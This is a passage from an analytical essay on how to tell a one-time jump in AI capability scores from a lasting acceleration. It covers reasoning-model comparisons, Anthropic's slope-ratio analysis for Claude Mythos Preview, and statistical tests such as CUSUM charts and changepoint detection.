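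A controlled experiment avoids the guesswork about pairs. In *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one large model answer the same prompts twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, which produced 1.6 million pairs of answers. They trained small models of five sizes on one set of answers or the other, without reinforcement learning, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On open-ended questions and mathematics, 3-billion-parameter models trained on the reasoning answers matched or came close to 14-billion-parameter models trained on the plain ones. The benefit was less consistent on general multiple-choice questions.

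If the base models were pre-trained on the same amount of text, their training compute was proportional to their size, and this gain is equivalent to nearly 5 times as much training compute. Answers took about 7 times as much compute on open-ended questions, and 10 to 15 times as much on general multiple-choice ones. However, Boizard and colleagues measured only the effect of learning from written-out reasoning, in models far smaller than the leading ones.

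### A tenfold gain in years

How many years of ordinary progress a tenfold gain equals depends on whether we count only better algorithms or also growth in training compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes ln 10 / ln 6, or about 1.3 years. Training compute was also growing about fourfold a year. If both trends continued, effective compute would grow about 24-fold a year.

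| Yearly progress to compare with | Threefold gain | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone, 4 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| Better algorithms alone, 6 times | 0.6 years | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Both together, 24 times | 0.3 years | 0.7 years | 1.4 years |
| Capability score at its rate before April 2024 | 0.5 years | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

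The last two rows are the fairest comparison for a trend in capability scores, since both compute and algorithms drive that trend. By that comparison, the first gain equals roughly eight to thirteen months of progress. However, the sixfold rate is very uncertain. It could be anywhere from 1 to 50 times, depending on which models Ho and colleagues used to measure the effect of compute.

We can also compare their results with the jump on the ECI. On their scale, a model gains 0.168 units each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so a tenfold increase gives 0.39 units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, which uses them as its anchors. A tenfold increase in compute is therefore worth about 9 ECI points, or between 7 and 11 if we use the paper's separate estimates for the three model families.

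A jump of 4.7 points corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 3 times, and 8.1 points to nearly 8 times. For individual pairs in the paper's table, the same conversion gives about 21 times for GPT-4o and o1, and about 4 times for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of these are within Epoch AI's range of 1 to 100, but a threefold or fivefold gain fits the index as a whole better than a tenfold one. We would expect this if the original estimate came from subjects where reasoning helps most.

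### When the comparison group changes too

A comparison group only works if the new technique doesn't affect it, and reasoning models probably influenced models that don't reason. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 partly on the outputs of an early version of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3 therefore already had some of the benefit of reasoning, so the 6.6-point gap between it and DeepSeek-R1 probably understates the full effect.

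Suppose this kind of borrowing had raised each of the five later non-reasoning record-setters by 2 points. Without it, the non-reasoning line would be 1.3 points lower on 12 September 2024, and its slope would be 5.0 points a year instead of 6.4. The true jump would be about 6 points. Borrowing makes both the jump and the difference between the slopes look smaller than they are.

This objection applies less to Gemini 1.5 Pro, because twelve days is too short to train on another company's new model. The reasoning line was 5.1 points above Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the day Google released it. This comparison uses only one model, whose score is uncertain, but it suggests that borrowing doesn't greatly distort the estimate for September.

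By mid-2025 the problem was much worse. The Instruct version of Qwen3-235B, which came without the reasoning mode, scored 139.0, more than o1-preview and nearly as much as DeepSeek-R1. We can't use a model like this to estimate how far AI would have come without reasoning models.

There are also few later models without long reasoning, and Epoch AI's cut-off at GPT-4.5 excludes some of them. Adding Kimi K2, from July 2025, to the non-reasoning line raises the slope from 6.4 to 7.0 points a year and reduces the jump to 4.4. By then developers had put most of their effort into reasoning models, which may partly explain the slow progress of the others. The comparison with 14 points a year is therefore much less reliable than the comparison of levels in September 2024.

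The gap between the groups also reflects all the changes that arrived with reasoning models, not just written-out reasoning. Switching reasoning off in a finished model only shortens its answers and doesn't remove anything the model learned in training.

### The models that seemed to be early

If reasoning models caused the acceleration, it should have begun in September 2024, when o1-preview came out. But the hinge fits to the ECI place the bend in April, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June without long reasoning, already seemed to be on the faster trend on METR's chart. Its time horizon was nearly three times that of GPT-4 Turbo, released ten weeks earlier, and o1-preview's was only a little longer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

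The April date on the ECI is the easier part to explain, because a jump can make a fitted hinge bend months too early. Epoch AI's lines for models with and without reasoning, extended backwards, meet in early February 2024. Hinge fitting also finds bends too readily. When Ho and colleagues ran their hinge procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

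This doesn't explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result. It scored 130.0 on the ECI, about 4 points below the reasoning line extended back to its release date, but it made a large gain on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work. Some people suspected at the time that Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning on programming problems without training the model to write long reasoning. If so, part of the package arrived before September 2024, and dividing models by whether they write out their reasoning puts some of its effect in the group without reasoning.

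Another possibility is that progress sped up for all models in early 2024. From Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, the non-reasoning record rose by 11 points in a year, and those nine models lie very close to a line with a slope of 10.8 points a year. The reasoning models' slope of 14.2 is only 3.4 points higher. The scatter around the lines gives that difference a standard error of about 0.8, but the published intervals for the individual scores suggest the real uncertainty is larger.

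On this reading, something other than reasoning ended the slow period after GPT-4, and reasoning then added a jump of about 5 points and a fairly small increase in the slope. This reading fits the ECI scores well, but it leaves out GPT-4. Borrowing from reasoning models could also have raised the later scores, but it could not have raised those of the four models released before September 2024, which were already improving at 11.5 points a year.

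To choose between these explanations, outsiders would need to know how much reinforcement learning went into each model released in 2024, and developers haven't published that.

### How the first gain grew

Comparing levels in September 2024 gives the size of the first gain, but the technique kept changing after that. If OpenAI built all three of its early reasoning models on GPT-4o, their gains over the August 2024 version were 6.7 points for o1-preview, 13.6 for o1 and 18.0 for o3, all within about seven months. Some of that growth may have come from a better base model, especially for o3, but most of the improvement in this series came after the initial jump.

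Developers were still increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a very low level. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says this spending was $0.1 million to $1 million and rising quickly toward hundreds of millions. Comparing the first reasoning models with their predecessors captures only the effect of spending at the low end of that range.

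Repeating the on-and-off test with newer models doesn't show the later slope either. The gain hardly changed, from 6.6 points for DeepSeek in January 2025 to 5.7 for Qwen in July. A one-time gain would produce this result, but so would a technique that keeps making models better, if the versions without long reasoning also benefit from each improvement in training.

Whether the gains can continue depends partly on why the answers are getting longer. Ord worries that developers are making progress by using ever more tokens per question, which eventually becomes too expensive. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that a model may also use more tokens because it is doing longer tasks. Similarly, a person charges about twice as much for a job that takes twice as long, without being any less efficient.

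The useful measure is therefore the model's cost as a share of what a person would cost for the same task. If a new model does better only by raising that share, developers can't repeat the gain for long, because the model would end up costing more than a person. If it completes longer tasks at the same share, cost doesn't prevent further gains. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this second, repeatable kind, but illustrates the argument with invented data. Testing the claim would require data on costs and time horizons for the same models on the same tasks. If costs doubled faster than horizons, that would support Ord's concern.

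## Judging a single new score that stands above the trend

Most of the tests above need scores from after the break, and there are none yet when a model has only just come out above the old line. Anthropic was in this position in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about 6 points above a line that Anthropic's best models had followed for two years. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected partners, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

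Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has to judge whether AI has begun to compress two years of AI progress into one. A lasting doubling of the trend's slope could be a sign of this, but a one-time jump from one good idea or one larger model would not be.

### How Anthropic measured the bend

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and a slope ratio calculated from it. The calculation has four steps:

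1. Combine Epoch AI's public scores with Anthropic's internal ones, and fit the usual S-shaped curves to all of them. The data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.
2. Give each Claude model its best score across all its reasoning settings, and keep only the models that beat every earlier Claude model.
3. Put a break at one of the three models before Mythos Preview, fit one line before it and one after it, and divide the later slope by the earlier one.
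4. Repeat this for the other two models.

The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the break. Anthropic concluded that its trend had bent upwards, but said it did not know whether later models would continue the new trend.

Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few of them helped determine its score. Anthropic estimated the uncertainty by refitting the scale 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. In its June data, this gave Mythos Preview a score of 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. That interval is probably too narrow, like the earlier range of break dates from refits that left out 20% of the models. An interval twice as wide would reach almost down to the old trend line.

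Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks and models, and refitted the scale at each past release date using only the data available then. The second check is worth copying, because a method that finds a break at every release is useless. Anthropic found a bend in every test, but its size varied a lot. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths.

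### Why a jump gives a high slope ratio

Suppose the model at the break is exactly on the old line, which has slope b. A new model comes out s years later and scores J points above that line. It has gained bs + J points in s years, so the slope from one model to the other is

later slope = b + J/s

and the slope ratio is 1 + J/(bs). The jump is a fixed number of points, but the calculation spreads it over whatever time has passed since the break. The less time has passed, the steeper the later line looks.

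In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. The table puts these numbers into the formula.

| Break at | Days until Mythos Preview | Later slope from the formula | Later slope from Anthropic's fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 134 | 29 | 28.8 |
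| Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 61 | 48 | 67.4 |

A jump can therefore make the slope appear to double or more even if the underlying rate hasn't changed. The 5.8-point jump equals about five months of progress at the old rate. The ratio of the apparent slope to the old slope is 1 + (those five months ÷ the length of the window in months), which is 2.2 for a window of four and a half months and 3.6 for one of two months.

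The formula is only a rough guide. With the break at Opus 4.5, the later line also has to pass close to Opus 4.6, which pulls it down a little. Anthropic's earlier slopes were 15.5 and 15.7, not 13.6, so its ratios don't match the formula exactly. With the break at Opus 4.6, the formula gives a slope well below the reported one. Over two months, one point of error in either model's score changes the slope by 6 points a year, so an Opus 4.6 score slightly below the line would explain much of the gap. An earlier date for Mythos Preview would also explain much of it. If the chart dated it to mid-March instead of 7 April, a jump of 5.9 points would reproduce both reported slopes.

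Over such short windows, the ratio depends heavily on the date assigned to the model. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6. Dating the model from that day would give a ratio of about 11, although the model would be no better.

Waiting makes the ratio more informative, as long as the break stays fixed. If the only change was a one-time jump of 5.8 points, the ratio measured from the break to the latest model falls to 1.9 after six months, 1.4 after a year and 1.2 after two years. If the rate has doubled for good, the ratio stays at 2. Moving the break forward with each new release would lose this information, because the window would never get longer.

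### Why Anthropic did not credit AI with the bend

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace of progress.

Anthropic's main reason was that it could trace the gains to particular advances in human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advances without much help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is least able to support in public, because the advances are trade secrets. It gave outside reviewers more detail, but everyone else has to take the claim on trust.

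The timing also counts against Mythos Preview as the cause. The slope up to a model reflects the work done to build it, so any AI help must have come from earlier models. This argument is sound and anyone can check it, but Mythos Preview could still speed up the development of later models.

Anthropic then surveyed its staff, who put their productivity with Mythos Preview at about four times what it would be without AI (the geometric mean of widely spread answers). Anthropic argued that this would not make progress four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that the overall speed-up was less than twofold, and that reaching twofold would take roughly ten times as large a productivity gain.

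Suppose progress rises as a fixed power of productivity. If it takes a 40-fold productivity uplift to double the pace of progress, the exponent is about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that a real fourfold speed-up of staff would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. That implies an exponent of 0.4, in which case an uplift of less than sixfold would double the pace. Anthropic hasn't published enough to show which exponent is more accurate. The survey was an informal poll on the company's chat system with 130 responses, and Anthropic has warned against treating such quick answers as reliable.

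Finally, Anthropic looked into early reports that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries by itself and found them overstated. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic says it followed up only on the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had claimed.

All four reasons concern the cause of the bend, and none of them is evidence of whether it is a one-time jump or a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Human researchers could have found a single improvement, or a way of working that produces improvements faster for years. Even if Anthropic is right on every point, its progress could still have become permanently faster.

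Mythos Preview's size may be a more specific reason to expect a jump. According to leaked information, the model belongs to a new tier larger than Anthropic's Opus models. Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had scaled up or improved its pre-training. Like any one-time increase in compute, this would raise the score without changing the slope of the trend.

### The first new score came from a different kind of model

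Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), Anthropic publicly acknowledged that the new model was weaker than Mythos. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above the old trend line on the AECI, which is within the usual error.

In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi reasonably took this as confirmation that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its extra size. If a general improvement in Anthropic's methods had doubled the rate of progress for every model from early February, Opus 4.7 should have scored about 2.6 points above the trend line. Its score was a little closer to the old trend than to that level, but the difference is small compared with the noise.

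Opus 4.7 is even weaker evidence that the best models had returned to their old rate. The trend tracks the best model at each date, and Opus 4.7 wasn't the best. A smaller model can stay on the old trend line while the largest models pull further ahead. Mythos Preview also had little time to help with Opus 4.7's development. Only 51 days passed between Mythos Preview's first internal use and the release of Opus 4.7, and Anthropic would have done much of the work on Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview was in use.

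The next release had the same limitation. Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 155.5, using only 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25. On the same 11, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1 and Mythos Preview 158.3. Since Opus 4.8 also did not set a record, the slope ratios did not change.

### The next record and the models after it

Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June, was the first real test because it beat Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair gives Mythos 5 a score of 161.3. The table shows how far each later model was above the old line. The last two distances are approximate because they come from extending that line at 13.6 points a year from 7 April.

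| Model | Release | AECI score (95% interval) | Points above the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8) | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 154.1 on the 11 evaluations | 1.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | 5.0 |

The record rose by 2.4 points in the 63 days from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, or 13.8 points a year, which is almost exactly the old slope. Anthropic concluded that the trend line had shifted up with Mythos Preview and kept its old slope. It found the result inconsistent with compounding, in which the gap between the record and the old line should have kept growing.

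The conclusion is plausible, but one new score can't strongly support it. At 28.8 points a year, the record would have risen by 5.0 points instead of 2.4. If each score is typically off by 1.2 points, the difference between two scores is typically off by 1.7, so the observed gain is only about one and a half standard errors below the predicted 5.0. The steepest line in Anthropic's range, at 67.4 points a year, clearly failed because it predicted a gain of 11.6 points.

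Claude Opus 5 then scored 162.1, nominally the highest score so far. It was the first Opus model clearly above the old trend line. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" and did not interpret the score as another change of slope. Although Opus 5 scored 0.8 points higher than Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the two as level and left Opus 5 out of the record-setting series.

Leaving it out makes little difference for the best models. Anthropic's highest score in late July was about 162, whichever model counts as the leader. The shifted line predicts 162.9 for that date, and a line with a slope of 28.8 predicts 167.4.

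For the Opus models alone, however, the height above the old line grew from 1.0 to about 5.0 points in the 99 days between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. By the formula above, that is an apparent slope of 28 points a year, as if their rate had doubled. This could be the same jump reaching a smaller class of models three months later, or it could be the start of faster progress. Again, we would need scores from the next few models to tell which.

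Anthropic's internal measures also showed no sudden change when Opus 5 arrived. In July the company said AI assistance was still "short" of doubling its pace, after saying "well short" in June. It publishes few of the numbers behind these statements, so an outsider can't tell whether the change in wording means anything.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of its next model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them describes Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up research inside the company as in line with current trends, but this doesn't establish what happened to the slope of the scores. A record-setting model released that day would have an AECI of 164.4 on the shifted line, or 170.5 with a slope of 28.8. A score near either number would be much better evidence than the June score was.

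### The public index shows a smaller departure

Anthropic's trend line includes only its own models, and their AECI scores rely heavily on its internal benchmarks. Epoch AI's public index offers a partial check, since it includes Fable 5. A line fitted to record-setting reasoning models from all developers up to December 2025 reaches 160.7 on Fable 5's release date. Fable 5 scored 162.5, only 1.8 points above that line. On Anthropic's scale, the same underlying model was nearly 6 points above the company's line.

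These results are compatible. Anthropic's earlier models may have been behind other companies' best models, in which case a large jump for Anthropic would have been a small one for the industry. Anthropic may also have improved its models most on the kinds of tasks its internal benchmarks cover. The smaller number is the better starting point for using Mythos Preview as evidence about AI progress in general.

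The writer Ramez Naam used Claude Opus to try to convert Mythos Preview's AECI score to the public scale, and the result was less impressive than Anthropic's chart. At least one point on his graph, for Claude 3 Opus, appears not to match its public score, so the conversion needs checking before anyone relies on it. The comparison with Fable 5 avoids the conversion, but that model came out two months later.

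People who expect a lasting faster pace can accept all of this. They argue that models like Mythos Preview already save researchers a lot of time, and that this help will show up in later models even if the jump came from size and human ideas. They could be right even if Mythos Preview isn't the first point on a steeper line, but its score isn't evidence for their view, because the help would come afterwards.

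Using the slope ratio as a forecast can greatly overstate future progress. The middle of Anthropic's range is about 3. If time horizons had been doubling every three months and now grew three times as fast, they would double every month. After a year, they would be about 4,000 times as long instead of 16 times. If the ratio came from a one-time jump, almost all of that difference would be error.

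### Write down both forecasts before the next release

The analyst should settle the details as soon as a surprising score appears, before anyone knows the next one:

1. Fit the old line without the new model.
2. Write down a jump forecast, which keeps the old slope but starts at the new level, and at least one forecast with a steeper slope.
3. Decide which models will count. For a trend in Anthropic's best models, this means the next record-setters and leaves out smaller models like Opus 4.7.
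4. Fix the version of the index, or plan to recalculate every score together when the index changes.
5. State how much scatter to expect and how strong the evidence must be before choosing a forecast.

The number of releases needed depends on the scatter. In the earlier fit of a jump and slope change to 18 record-setting models on the public index, scores were typically about 1.2 points from the line. Let σ be this scatter and Δ the time between releases. With n evenly spaced scores, the earlier formula for the variance of a slope gives a standard error of

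σ / (Δ × √(n(n² − 1)/12))

Here n includes the model that made the jump, because its score is uncertain too. Anthropic's latest record-setting models had come out about 66 days apart. If we accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of noticing a real change, the two slopes have to differ by about 2.5 standard errors.

| Later slope compared with the old one | Extra points per release | Further records needed | Time |
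|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 0.6 | 6 | 13 months |
| 1.5 times | 1.2 | 4 | 9 months |
| 2 times | 2.5 | 2 | 4 months |
| 5 times | 9.8 | 1 | 2 months |

Two more records would therefore be enough to tell a jump from a lasting doubling. If the typical error is 2 points instead of 1.2, it would take three. More frequent releases are of limited help because the gap between the two paths grows with time. Several models released in the same month would mostly reduce the noise.

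By late July 2026 two more scores were available, although Anthropic doesn't count the second as a record. A line through Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 has a slope of 11.0 points a year, with a standard error of 5.7 if the scatter is 1.2 points. With that scatter, the scores favour the old slope over one of 28.8 points a year by about 100 to 1, but with a scatter of 2 points they favour it by only about 6 to 1.

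A smaller lasting increase is still quite possible. Even with the lower scatter, the scores are less than 4 times as likely under the old slope as under one 50% steeper. The method is also slightly biased towards finding a jump, because Mythos Preview attracted attention for its high score, and unusually high scores tend to include some luck. If its score was one point too high, the later slope should be 14.5 instead of 11.0.

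### Keeping a running total

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM chart, is a simple way to update the comparison with each release. Factories use such charts to notice when a machine has drifted out of adjustment. The analyst subtracts the forecast from each new score and divides by the scatter to get z. The running total is then

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + z − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 keeps ordinary noise from adding up, and the analyst raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, often 4 or 5.

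Against the old line, Mythos Preview's 5.8 points give a z of 4.8 and a total of 4.3, which immediately passes a limit of 4. This alarm means only that the score doesn't fit the old line. If the analyst leaves the chart running, the total will keep climbing after either a jump or a slope change, because every later model will also be above the old line. The total rises by the same amount with each model after a jump, but by increasing amounts after a slope change.

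Starting a second chart from the jump forecast is easier. If progress has returned to its old rate, the chart's total should stay near zero. If the slope has doubled and records come every 66 days, the total should reach about 1.5 after one release and 5 after two. The actual total was 0 after Mythos 5 and still 0 after Opus 5, which scored slightly below the forecast. But this chart treats the new starting level as known, so an error in Mythos Preview's score would affect every later z. This is another reason to check the result against a fitted slope.

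Bayesian online changepoint detection replaces the alarm with a set of probabilities. At any moment, the current trend could have lasted for one release, two releases, three and so on. The method keeps a probability for each of these lengths and updates them when a new score arrives:

1. For each possible length, fit a trend to that many recent models and calculate how likely the new score is under it.
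2. Multiply this by the old probability of that length and by the chance that no change has just occurred. This gives the weight for a trend that continues.
3. Add up the weights for a change at this release, using the assumed chance of a change and how likely the new score would be after one.
4. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.

The answer can depend heavily on how much scatter the analyst assumes. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a change at each release, and that a change typically moves the level up or down by about 5 points. Mythos Preview's score then gives odds of about 1,600 to 1 in favour of a change if the scatter is 1.2 points, but only 1.5 to 1 if it is 2 points. The analyst should therefore report the result for several levels of scatter.

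The standard method also doesn't distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting increase in the rate of progress. It starts a new trend after a break and estimates the new slope from later scores. To compare the two explanations directly, the analyst can assign a starting probability to the jump forecast and to each steeper forecast, then update them all after each release.

### How well an automatic alarm works in simulation

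Ho and colleagues tested a similar alarm on simulated data. They gave the simulated models a sudden, lasting acceleration while benchmark difficulty kept rising at a constant rate. They turned these hidden values into noisy benchmark scores, reconstructed the capability scale from the scores alone, and fitted two lines to it, estimating where the slope changed. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one was above a chosen threshold.

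With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. Noise had the greatest effect, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. An eightfold acceleration was not much easier to detect than a doubling.

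Fast detection came with the high rate of false alarms described earlier. The rate averaged 38% but ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose a real doubling always sets off the alarm and we think there is a 10% chance that one has happened. At the average false alarm rate, an alarm raises that chance to only about 23%.

On the real scores up to 2025, the same method found a ratio of 1.95 with a break in April 2024, just below the threshold of 2 for a detection. With a fixed threshold, a tiny revision of the data can therefore change the conclusion. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, and suggest replacing the method with ones designed to test data as they arrive.

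Epoch AI also notes as a limitation that the simulation assumes a single break, while a real acceleration might build up gradually. For a case like Mythos Preview, a more important limitation is that none of the simulated trends included a jump. Each either kept its slope or changed it permanently. By the J/s formula, a jump worth three months of ordinary progress would raise the ratio to 2 when measured three months after the break, setting off the alarm even though the slope had not changed. A more useful simulation would include jumps of different sizes and record how often they triggered false alarms of a lasting acceleration, and how many months passed before those alarms stopped.
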